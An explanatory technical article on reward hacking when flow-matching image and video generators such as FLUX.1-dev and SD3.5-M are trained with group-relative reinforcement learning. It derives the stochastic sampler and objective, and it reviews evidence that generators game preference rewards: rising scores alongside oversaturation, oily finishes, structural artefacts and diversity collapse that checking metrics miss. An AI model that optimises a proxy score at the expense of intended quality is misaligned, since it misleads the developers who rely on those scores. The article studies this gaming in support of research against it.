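# Reward hacking in group-relative reinforcement learning for flow-matching image and video models

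## How is a flow-matching generator trained with group-relative reinforcement learning?

Reward hacking is a common failure in machine learning in which a system learns to score well on a measure but does worse at what its designers wanted the measure to track. In image and video generation, the measure is usually the score from a second neural network that predicts how much people would like a picture. When developers train a generator against such a network for long enough, the score often keeps rising while the pictures develop artefacts, become oversaturated or converge on one style (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*).

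Well-known flow-matching models include the image generators FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) from Stability AI, and the video generator HunyuanVideo from Tencent. Each was first trained on a huge collection of captioned images or videos to produce a base model. Learning to imitate this collection does not guarantee the right number of cats, legible lettering or pictures that people prefer, so developers add a second phase, reinforcement learning. In this phase, the model generates outputs, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

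Since May 2025, the usual algorithm for this second phase has been Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from work on language models. Two research groups adapted it to flow matching that month. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to raise SD3.5-M's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects the prompt asks for, and from 59% to 92% on rendering text. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to FLUX.1-dev, HunyuanVideo and two other models. Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers since then.

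### From noise to picture

A flow-matching model makes a picture by moving a sample of random noise, a little at a time, along a path. To define the path, take a real picture $x_0$ (in practice a compressed numerical code of it, called a latent), draw noise $x_1$ of the same size from a Gaussian distribution, and mix the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean picture and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. (Some papers count time the other way round.) This straight-line version of flow matching goes by the name of rectified flow. Along the line the point moves at the constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$, and a neural network $v_\theta$, which receives the mixture, the time and the prompt $c$, learns to predict that velocity by minimising the squared error

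$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

Many pairs of picture and noise can produce the same mixture, so the network's best prediction is the average of their velocities. The predicted velocity $v_\theta$ also gives estimates of the picture, $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta$, and the noise, $\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$.

Generation starts from fresh noise at $t=1$ and follows the velocity to $t=0$. This means solving the ordinary differential equation (ODE) $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$, which a computer approximates in short steps, $x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - v_\theta\,\Delta t$. The only randomness in this ODE sampler is the starting noise, so the same noise and prompt produce the same picture.

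### Denoising as a series of decisions

Both founding papers apply reinforcement learning by treating each denoising step as an action, an idea that Xue and colleagues take from earlier work on diffusion models. The state is the prompt $c$, the time $t$ and the current latent $x_t$. The action is the next latent $x_{t-\Delta t}$. The policy $\pi_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t} \mid x_t, c)$ is the probability that the model takes that action. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when a reward function $R(x_0, c)$ scores the finished image.

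Each image gets a single reward for its ten or twenty-five denoising steps, and the standard method credits every step with that reward. Early steps determine the layout and later ones the detail, but when an image has a good composition and an ugly sky, all the steps get the same credit. A fair number of later papers propose ways to divide the credit better.

### Why the deterministic sampler will not do

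*CrystalGRPO* (2026), which applies the method to predicting crystal structures, gives two reasons why GRPO cannot use the ODE sampler unmodified. GRPO has to compare different attempts at the same task, but a deterministic sampler does not explore. GRPO also needs the probability of each step, but a deterministic step has no usable probability.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes that an ODE sampler still draws its starting noise at random, so twenty-four different starts give twenty-four different pictures. But the sampler adds no randomness after that, so no step can be better or worse than an alternative it might have taken at the same point.

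The second, more serious reason is that an ODE makes GRPO's probability ratio unusable. GRPO weights each step by the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the old one. Under an ODE, the old model puts all of its probability on a single next latent and the updated model puts all of its probability on a slightly different one, so the ratio is zero or undefined. One could instead compute the probability of the finished image, but *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) notes that this is hard because flow models define that probability only implicitly, through the ODE. Computing it often requires differentiating through the solver or using an approximation.

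### Adding noise without changing the destination

The way out is to add a little fresh noise at every step and correct for it. Noise alone would spread the samples too widely at each time $t$, and the network would then meet latents unlike any it saw in training. The correction is a drift back towards regions where samples are dense. How strong it has to be follows from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the density $p_t$ of a cloud of randomly moving points changes. Under the ODE the density changes only because the velocity carries points along. Noise of strength $\sigma_t$ adds a spreading term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2 \nabla^2 p_t$. Since $\nabla^2 p_t = \nabla\cdot(p_t \nabla \log p_t)$, a drift of size $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2 \nabla \log p_t$ cancels it exactly. The outcome is a stochastic differential equation (SDE),

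$$dx_t = \Big[ v_\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\, \nabla \log p_t(x_t) \Big] dt + \sigma_t\, dw,$$

where $dw$ is the random increment and time runs from 1 down to 0. At every $t$ its samples have the same distribution as those of the ODE, though any single path now wanders.

The formula would be useless if $\nabla \log p_t$, the direction in which density rises fastest, called for a second network. It does not. Given the clean picture, $x_t$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $t$, and from this it follows that $\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\hat{x}_1/t$, where $\hat{x}_1$ is the guess at the noise that the velocity already supplies. Substitute that, replace the continuous equation by steps of length $\Delta t$ (the Euler–Maruyama rule, which holds the drift fixed within a step), and the SDE sampler is

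$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Big[ v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big) \Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The stochastic sampling step is the ordinary ODE step, except that it removes a little more of the predicted noise and adds fresh noise in its place.

Each step now has a probability. Everything in the formula except the last term is a fixed quantity once $x_t$ is known. Call it $\mu_\theta$. The next latent is then Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_t^2 \Delta t$, so that

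$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\| x_{t-\Delta t} - \mu_\theta \|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \Delta t} + \text{constant}.$$

The SDE is guaranteed to preserve the distribution only when the steps are infinitely small, but training uses finite steps. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) shows that, at realistic step sizes, the extra drift removes less noise than the last term adds at every step. With Flow-GRPO's noise strength and ten evenly spaced steps, the paper's formula gives a leftover noise level of about 0.08 at the end, where it should be zero. The excess noise is visible as grain in the images that the reward model scores. *Precise* (2026) confirms that the Euler–Maruyama step adds excess noise even if the network is perfect.

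Wang and Yu propose a different step that keeps the total noise on schedule. With it, training converged faster on both human-preference and detector-based rewards. The final reward was higher for human preference but about the same for the detector-based rewards, which would make sense if grain distorts human-preference scores more than object-detector scores. However, a higher reward doesn't by itself show that the pictures are better. According to *Precise*, the step is also exact only in the artificial case where the latent fully determines the clean picture.

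### The objective

For one prompt, GRPO generates a group of $G$ outputs and scores them $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

Outputs that score above the group's average get a positive advantage, and the update makes them more probable, while those below the average get a negative advantage and become less probable. Older algorithms train an additional network, the critic, to estimate what reward to expect in a given state. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the estimate instead, which avoids the difficulty of training another large network.

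The importance ratio compares the model under training with the model that generated the output, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, at a single step:

$$r_{i,t}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(x^i_{t-\Delta t} \mid x^i_t, c)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x^i_{t-\Delta t} \mid x^i_t, c)} .$$

It equals 1 until the first update and moves away from 1 afterwards. Multiplying it by the advantage and averaging over outputs and steps gives something one could maximise directly, but the same batch of pictures would then justify an arbitrarily large change to the model. So GRPO clips. With a small number $\varepsilon$, the clipped term for output $i$ at step $t$ is

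$$J_{i,t} = \min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big).$$

The full objective averages this term over the $G$ outputs and their $T$ steps, then subtracts a penalty with weight $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\text{mean}_{i,t}\, J_{i,t} \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The clipped term stops growing once the ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ for a good output or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ for a bad one. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to push the ratio past these limits, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from crossing them. It also has faults in flow models, which a separate section covers.

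The last term is the KL penalty, which charges the model for leaving the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two Gaussians with equal variance it has a simple form:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^{2} \| v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}} \|^2 .$$

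The penalty is thus a weighted squared distance between two velocity predictions, and it costs one additional pass through the base model per step.

At the first update, the gradient of the log-probability points from the mean $\mu_\theta$ towards the latent that the sampler reached, which is the direction of the sampled noise $\epsilon$. The update moves the model's prediction slightly in that direction if the finished picture scored above average, and away from it if the picture scored below average. No gradient passes through the reward function, so the reward can come from a rule or a text reader as well as from a neural network. Without that gradient, the method has no information about why a picture scored well, so it reinforces every effect of the noise, and only the effects that correlate with reward remain after averaging over many groups.

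### One training step, from prompt to update

DanceGRPO's published settings for image and video models make a concrete case.

1. Draw 32 prompts and store a copy of the current model as $\theta_{\text{old}}$.
2. For each prompt, generate 12 pictures with the SDE sampler. FLUX.1-dev and HunyuanVideo take 25 steps each. That comes to 384 pictures and 9,600 denoising steps. Keep every intermediate latent.
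3. Score the finished pictures with one or more reward models.
4. Compute the advantages within each group of 12. If there are several reward models, normalise each one's scores separately and add up the resulting advantages. Reward models work on different scales, and adding the raw scores would let the widest scale dominate.
5. Pick 60% of the steps at random, 15 of the 25. For these, compute the probability of the stored step under the current model and form the ratio.
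6. Update the weights by gradient ascent on the clipped objective, four times per batch, with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Then start again with new prompts.

Leaving out 40% of the denoising steps during training saves computation and lowers the reward only slightly, but it matters which steps are left out. When Xue and colleagues trained the image version of HunyuanVideo on only the noisiest 30% of steps, those steps contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement, but the model still improved less than it did when trained on all the steps.

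### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO compared

The two methods share the objective and the SDE. They differ in settings that look minor and turn out to bear on hacking.

| | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Noise strength $\sigma_t$ | $a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a = 0.7$ | constant, 0.3 |
| Starting noise within a group | separate for each output | the same for all outputs |
| KL penalty | part of the objective | off by default |
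| Denoising steps per training sample | 10 (40 when generating for use) | 25 for FLUX.1-dev and HunyuanVideo |
| Group size | 24 | 12 |
| Main models | SD3.5-M | Stable Diffusion v1.4, FLUX.1-dev, HunyuanVideo, SkyReels-I2V |

The two noise schedules concentrate exploration at different stages of sampling. Flow-GRPO's noise level is high early on (2.1 at $t=0.9$) and falls as the picture forms (0.7 at $t=0.5$, about 0.23 at $t=0.1$). DanceGRPO's is constant at 0.3, which exceeds Flow-GRPO's only over roughly the last 15% of the path, where fine texture takes shape. Xue and colleagues chose 0.3 by trial on FLUX.1-dev. Less noise clearly hurt the reward, and more sometimes left the trained model producing noisy images.

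If all outputs in a group share starting noise, they differ only through the noise added during sampling. Xue and colleagues adopted shared starting noise because giving each output its own led to reward hacking in their video runs. Flow-GRPO originally used separate starting noise, and its code has offered shared starting noise as an option since July 2025.

The papers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues keep it to guard against reward hacking, while Xue and colleagues dropped it after seeing minimal difference in performance without it. Later software such as verl-omni, a library for this kind of training, lets the user choose. Its documentation lists a switch for the KL term alongside settings for group size, noise level, clipping range and a cap on the size of advantages.

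Generating samples takes up much of the compute used in training. Liu and colleagues reduce it by training on images generated in ten steps, while keeping forty steps for actual use. Ten-step images are visibly worse, but Liu and colleagues argue that this does not matter because all images in a group are degraded alike and the advantage depends only on how they compare. Xue and colleagues train with the SDE sampler and evaluate with the ODE sampler. In both cases, the images rewarded in training come from a different procedure than the ones a user would see.

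### What the rewards measure

A pointwise reward gives a score to one output on its own, and nearly all the rewards in this literature are of that type.

| Reward | What it scores | Use in the two founding papers |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | An object detector checks number, colour and position against the prompt by fixed rules | Flow-GRPO trains on it |
| Text-recognition (OCR) accuracy | A text reader compares the lettering in the picture with the lettering requested | Flow-GRPO trains on it |
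| PickScore | A network trained on users' choices between two pictures for their own prompts | Flow-GRPO trains on it |
| HPSv2, HPS-v2.1 | A network trained on human preferences between pictures, mostly a measure of visual appeal | DanceGRPO trains on it |
| CLIP score | How closely picture and prompt match according to CLIP, a network trained on captioned images | DanceGRPO trains on it |
| VideoAlign | A vision-language model rates a clip's visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt | DanceGRPO trains on the two quality ratings |
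| ImageReward | A network trained on human ratings of prompt fidelity and image quality | Flow-GRPO uses it as a check |
| UnifiedReward | A vision-language model trained to judge both images and video | Flow-GRPO uses it as a check |

The first two rows are explicit rules. GenEval's counting reward is $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so four cats where the prompt asks for five score 0.8. The text reward is $\max(0, 1 - e/L)$, where $e$ is the number of character edits needed to correct the lettering and $L$ is the length of the requested text. A model can't easily cheat on what these rules count, but they don't measure beauty, so the rest of the picture can get worse without lowering the reward. The learned rewards depend on the whole picture. They imitate human judgement accurately on the kind of pictures that people rated to train them, but are unreliable on others.

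### Proxy, gold and hacking

The proxy score is the score that training maximises. A gold score is a measure that researchers keep out of training and use as a stand-in for true quality. Flow-GRPO uses ImageReward and UnifiedReward this way. Reward hacking, which some papers call over-optimization, occurs when the proxy score rises while true quality, fidelity to the prompt or diversity falls. A fall in both quality and the proxy score is a training breakdown rather than reward hacking.

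The "gold" score in these papers usually comes from another reward model, so it is less authoritative than its name suggests. If the proxy and gold models were both trained on people's choices between generated images, both may overrate glossy pictures, and a run that makes every image glossier would then raise both scores. Divergence between the two scores is good evidence of hacking, but a rise in both is much weaker evidence that no hacking has occurred.

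### Which flaws a group can teach

GRPO has a built-in protection against some faults of the reward. Suppose that the reward of output $i$ consists of its true quality $q_i$, an error $b$ that is the same for the whole group, and an undeserved bonus for some feature $f_i$, for instance colour saturation:

$$R_i = q_i + b + \lambda f_i .$$

Subtract the group mean and $b$ is gone:

$$R_i - \bar{R} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + \lambda\,(f_i - \bar{f}) .$$

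Suppose four pictures of a dog receive rewards of 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the reward model is biased towards dogs and adds 0.05 to each reward, the advantages don't change. Liu and colleagues defend ten-step training with the same argument, but $b$ is now a loss of quality that lowers all 24 scores equally. Wang and Yu's complaint about grain is compatible with this, because they are concerned with grain that changes the ranking, and therefore the advantages.

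After subtracting the group mean, the saturation bonus contributes only through $f_i - \bar{f}$. If all the pictures in a group are equally saturated, that term is zero and the group provides no training signal about saturation, however large $\lambda$ is. Training can therefore exploit a flaw in the reward only where outputs for the same prompt differ in the feature that the flaw favours. The settings compared above, including noise strength, noise schedule and shared or separate starting points, determine which features vary within a group and therefore which flaws training can exploit.

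This protection is limited because the baseline, the group's mean reward, changes during training. Suppose the more saturated images in a group get slightly higher advantages. The update makes saturation slightly more probable, including for other prompts, because the same weights serve every prompt. In the next round, all the images are a little more saturated and the group's mean reward is higher, so each image is compared with a higher baseline. Each round rewards only a small difference, but the changes add up over hundreds of rounds. Clipping is relative only to the model that generated the latest batch, so it doesn't track the total change. The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that compares the current model with the one training started from.

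## What gets worse while the reward rises, and do the usual metrics notice?

This slow accumulation is clearest in runs that train on the human-preference model HPS. Xue and colleagues show pictures of a blue sports car from six points in a FLUX.1-dev run, between iteration 0 and iteration 300. At their usual settings, the model has generated about 115,000 pictures for scoring by iteration 300. The tones get brighter and the details richer as training continues, and early on this may well be progress. But models trained only on HPS-v2.1 tend to produce pictures with an unnatural finish, which Xue and colleagues call "oily", even for a plain prompt like "A photo of cup".

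They also quantified the change for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older diffusion model. No run used PickScore or GenEval for training.

| Base model | Training reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |
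| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | none | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | HPS-v2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |

On FLUX.1-dev, training on HPS-v2.1 alone raises that score by about a fifth and lowers GenEval by about 15%. The pictures score as more appealing, but the model more often gets the objects, their number or their colours wrong. Adding CLIP as a second reward loses roughly two fifths of the HPS gain but raises GenEval to 0.687, above the base model. The GenEval result is better evidence than the higher CLIP score in that run, because the model was trained on CLIP.

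On Stable Diffusion v1.4, by contrast, HPS-v2.1 alone raises all four scores, including GenEval, and adding CLIP barely changes GenEval. This is plausibly because the older model makes so many mistakes that a more appealing picture is usually also more correct, whereas FLUX.1-dev starts out good enough that a picture can become more appealing without becoming more correct. If so, a reward that looks safe on a weak base model may still damage a strong one.

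*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on several pointwise rewards, as baselines for its own pairwise method. All the runs used the same 5,000 prompts, with eight pictures per prompt from shared starting noise and 25 denoising steps. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but the pictures became severely oversaturated at around training step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures degraded more slowly, drifting towards an unnaturally dark style.

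These two runs share a base model, an algorithm and a set of prompts, yet one ends up producing garishly coloured images and the other gloomy ones. The direction of the drift must therefore come largely from the reward model. Wang and colleagues attribute the speed of the drift instead to how GRPO normalises rewards.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding CLIP to HPSv2 by summing the raw scores, which reduced the oversaturation but didn't remove it. Xue and colleagues were happier with the same combination, but they summed normalised advantages instead.

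Other preference rewards have similar effects. In a review of earlier work, *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as typical results of training on PickScore or HPS.

### Rewards that check a rule

Training on rewards for legible text or correct objects damages the parts of a picture that those rewards don't measure. In *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with Flow-GRPO on text-recognition accuracy produces noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds when prompted for a storefront with a word on its sign. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes worse cases, including distorted bodies and nearly identical pictures from different seeds.

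The damage is milder when GenEval is the reward. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) reports that PickScore falls modestly late in training, and attributes the drop to GenEval rewarding simple, unambiguous images that its object detector recognises easily. It also concludes from a rising CLIP score that the GenEval gains are not reward hacking. That conclusion is too strong, because GenEval and CLIP score both measure how well an image matches its prompt, and both could rise while the images became plainer or less realistic.

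### The same rewards on another kind of generator

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most systematic comparison of rewards, but none of the generators it studies is a flow-matching model. It trains the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that produces a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model produces text. Because Janus-Pro has no velocity field or SDE sampler, the study provides no evidence about faults specific to flow matching, though it is good evidence about what the rewards encourage.

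Hong and colleagues compared four reward settings:

- HPS;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training ran for about 3,000 steps. For HPS they plot only the first 1,200, because the metrics begin to collapse shortly afterwards.

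Some failures depend on the reward. HPS leads first to vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then to oversaturated pictures in which objects are less accurate and less well placed. Grounding DINO and ORM lead to simple scenes centred on one object, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gives steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still look saturated.

Structural artefacts, by contrast, appear under every reward tested. Tennis rackets bend in impossible ways, limbs appear twice, and in one picture a human body has a bear's head. Hong and colleagues conclude that none of these rewards reliably enforces correct local structure, so the model can raise its score without learning to draw coherent objects.

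Their results again suggest that the strength of the base model matters. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades images, HPS training improved the smaller Janus-Pro on all three criteria: consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. For the larger Janus-Pro, it raised aesthetics from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. This resembles the contrast between Stable Diffusion v1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, but the pattern is less clear on another benchmark, EvalAlign, where faithfulness fell slightly for both sizes.

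### Scores that rise with the damage

Researchers who train on HPSv2 usually check the result with other reward models. Wang and colleagues used PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic, a small network that predicts an image's beauty from its CLIP embedding. They call these "independent quality metrics" because they didn't train on any of them. They also measured prompt fidelity with GenEval, T2I-CompBench (which covers attributes, spatial relations and counting) and their own UniGenBench.

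| Training reward for FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |

In the HPSv2 run, the pictures turn garish and scores fall on all three tests of prompt fidelity. All three quality metrics still go up, so anyone who saw only those would call the run a success.

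The increases are small, however. PickScore is a Bradley–Terry model, which means that the difference between two pictures' scores gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} .$$

A PickScore gap of 0.20 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 55 to 45. Xue and colleagues report PickScore divided by 100. On the undivided scale, training with HPS-v2.1 as the only reward raises PickScore by 0.6, which corresponds to about 65 to 35. That run's GenEval score fell by 15%. Its PickScore was still slightly higher than that of the run that added CLIP, although the run with CLIP did far better on GenEval.

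In the detailed results, the HPSv2 run's counting score falls on both outside benchmarks, from 71.6 to 62.8 on GenEval and from 61.9 to 56.3 on T2I-CompBench. Shape and texture scores improve on T2I-CompBench. Colour gets worse on GenEval but slightly better on T2I-CompBench, and the two benchmarks also give conflicting results for object position.

The UnifiedReward run is more worrying because its pictures gradually become unnaturally dark while every overall score in the table rises, including the three for prompt fidelity. A dark picture can still contain the right number of objects in the right places. The fidelity tests detected a problem in the HPSv2 run because that run also made the model worse at following prompts. If a run damages only the look of the pictures, none of these six measures has to fall.

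Two gaps weaken this evidence. Wang and colleagues don't give the training step of the models in their tables, so the HPSv2 scores may come from before or after the collapse. They also don't report a human comparison of the trained models, so the claim that the pictures look worse rests on their own judgement and the examples they print. A sceptic could argue that a moderately trained HPSv2 model makes prettier pictures that follow the prompt less closely, and that many people would accept that trade-off.

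Xue and colleagues' human evaluation gives this reply some support. On 240 prompts for FLUX.1-dev, artists preferred the trained model's pictures to the base model's. Xue and colleagues don't specify whether they trained that model on HPS alone or on HPS and CLIP, which matters here. The result also doesn't support the reply for runs that continue past the point of collapse.

### Why reward models can share a mistake

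The usual reward models have much in common. HPSv2 and PickScore both start from CLIP, and Aesthetic works from CLIP's features. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network that relates images to text. The three preference models also learned from similar data:

| Reward model | Starting network | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | About 500,000 comparisons from users of a public website |
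| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 judgements on 433,760 pairs of generated images |
| ImageReward | BLIP | About 137,000 expert rankings of generated images |

(The figures come from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) for PickScore and ImageReward, and from *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) for HPSv2.)

If the raters tended to pick the more colourful of two pictures, each network would learn to score colourful pictures higher, but none would have been trained on enough extremely saturated pictures to learn when more colour should stop raising the score.

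The notation for group rewards makes the consequence easy to see. Suppose the proxy score of a picture is $R = q + \lambda f$, where $q$ is true quality and $f$ is the saturation of its colours, and a checking metric is $M = q + \mu f$. Training changes average quality by $\Delta q$ and average saturation by $\Delta f$, so

$$\Delta R = \Delta q + \lambda\,\Delta f, \qquad \Delta M = \Delta q + \mu\,\Delta f .$$

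Say quality falls by 1 and saturation rises by 10. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the proxy score rises by 2. A metric with $\mu = 0.2$ also rises, by 1, even though nobody trained on it. With $\mu = 0.05$ it falls by 0.5 and gives a useful warning. A metric is therefore a good check when its errors differ from the proxy's. Keeping it out of training is necessary but doesn't guarantee that its errors will differ.

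*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that HPS has such a bias. For a prompt that asked for a minimalist style, the generator returned an oily, over-rendered picture, which a human scored low and HPS-v2.1 scored high. When Chen and colleagues added "realistic" to the text given to HPS-v2.1 with a glossy picture, the score dropped. So the network can distinguish a glossy picture from a realistic one, but it doesn't penalise gloss unless the prompt mentions realism.

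There is less evidence that the bias extends to other reward models. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied inpainting, or filling in a missing part of an image. It used different reward models to label which results were better, then trained a model on each set of labels. The model trained on HPSv2's labels scored well on other public reward models. GPT-4 also gave it high ratings when the base model was FLUX.1 Fill, but rated it far below the model trained on PickScore's labels when the base model was BrushNet. The paper suggests that HPSv2 and many other reward models may share biases.

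That remains a conjecture, since GPT-4 has biases too and the training method was not GRPO. The follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), also shows that HPSv2's advantage with the public reward models was uneven. HPSv2 came first or second in nine of twelve evaluations with FLUX.1 Fill but in only four of twelve with BrushNet. Labels from an ensemble of reward models did better overall, perhaps because averaging weakens each model's own biases, though it can't remove a bias that all the models share.

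Hong and colleagues tested more directly whether reward models miss the same faults. They collected 202 pairs of generated pictures, each with one clean picture and one that human judges had marked as containing artefacts, and counted how often each reward model scored the clean one higher.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
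| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS does about as well as a coin toss. So does DeQA, a network that rates image quality. Aesthetic and MANIQA, another quality rater, prefer the flawed picture more often than not. UnifiedReward is usually right when it gives different scores, but it gives the same score to nearly half the pairs. PickScore was not part of the test. ImageReward does best of these eight and still fails on about a third of the pairs. (Hong and colleagues built a further reward model for this very task, and it did better.)

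Failing to detect a defect is different from sharing a bias toward saturated colour. If a metric can't detect a doubled limb, the defect doesn't change the score, so a small gain in colour or sharpness is enough to raise it.

Shared errors also limit remedies that depend on disagreement between reward models. He et al. treat a picture's reward as suspect when the picture ranks much higher on the proxy than on Aesthetic and ImageReward. In Wang et al.'s HPSv2 run, average scores on both metrics rose. These averages don't show how individual pictures would rank, but the method is probably least sensitive where all three models make the same mistake.

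### What an average over single pictures leaves out

Diversity collapse escapes these metrics for a simpler reason. PickScore, ImageReward, GenEval and the others score one picture at a time, and the published figure is an average:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_i, c_i).$$

The average reward is calculated from each picture's separate score, so it doesn't measure variety. If four pictures of a dog score 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32, their average is 0.29, and replacing them with four copies of the best one raises it to 0.32. This loss of variety would raise the average even if the reward model agreed with every human judgement of individual pictures.

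The same sum explains why training tends towards collapse. If an objective only scores pictures individually, a model can maximise it by producing the highest-scoring picture for the prompt from every seed. Xue and colleagues observed a shift in this direction after training, when different seeds tended to give similar images of a yellow-haired boy cycling down a country road. They show this with pictures, and none of the scores in their tables could have revealed it.

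To measure diversity one has to compare pictures with each other. With $N$ pictures for one prompt and a distance $d$ between images, a simple measure is the average over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

*Reward Score Matching* plots reward against a diversity score based on DreamSim, a network that estimates how similar two images look to people. The plot shows how much variety each method loses to reach a given reward, so a method can't look better merely because it lost more variety.

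Chen and colleagues use the term "preference mode collapse" for a model's convergence on a narrow, high-scoring look, and criticize earlier work, including Flow-GRPO, for not evaluating diversity quantitatively. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally between identity, style, layout and tone. Each prompt contains an explicit keyword, such as the name of a style. Each category has its own measure of how much of the requested range the images cover, so a model that gives every face the same features or every style the same glossy finish will score badly.

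DivGenBench's identity test measures variety across prompts, while the average distance $D$ above measures variety across seeds. A model could therefore pass the identity test with a near-zero $D$ if it drew a different face for each description but repeated that face for every seed.

### Checking the prompt point by point

UniGenBench, a benchmark built by Wang and colleagues, breaks each of its 600 prompts into one to five requirements, called test points. These cover ten broad abilities, such as layout, grammar, text and logical reasoning, most of which are subdivided further. For a prompt about a steamed bun standing on one leg on a giant abacus, one test point might be the pose and another the abacus. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a vision-language model from Google, wrote the prompts and a description of each point. Each model being tested generates four pictures per prompt. Gemini then receives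 the picture, the prompt and the descriptions, and returns a pass or fail for each point with a short justification. A category's score is the share of points that pass.

A list of narrow questions leaves less room for a general preference for glossy pictures than a single overall score does, and it also shows what went wrong. The largest drop in the HPSv2 run is in style, from 83.9 to 75.2, more than twice the next largest. This fits Chen and colleagues' example of the minimalist prompt, because a model that gives every image the same finish will fail when the prompt asks for a different one.

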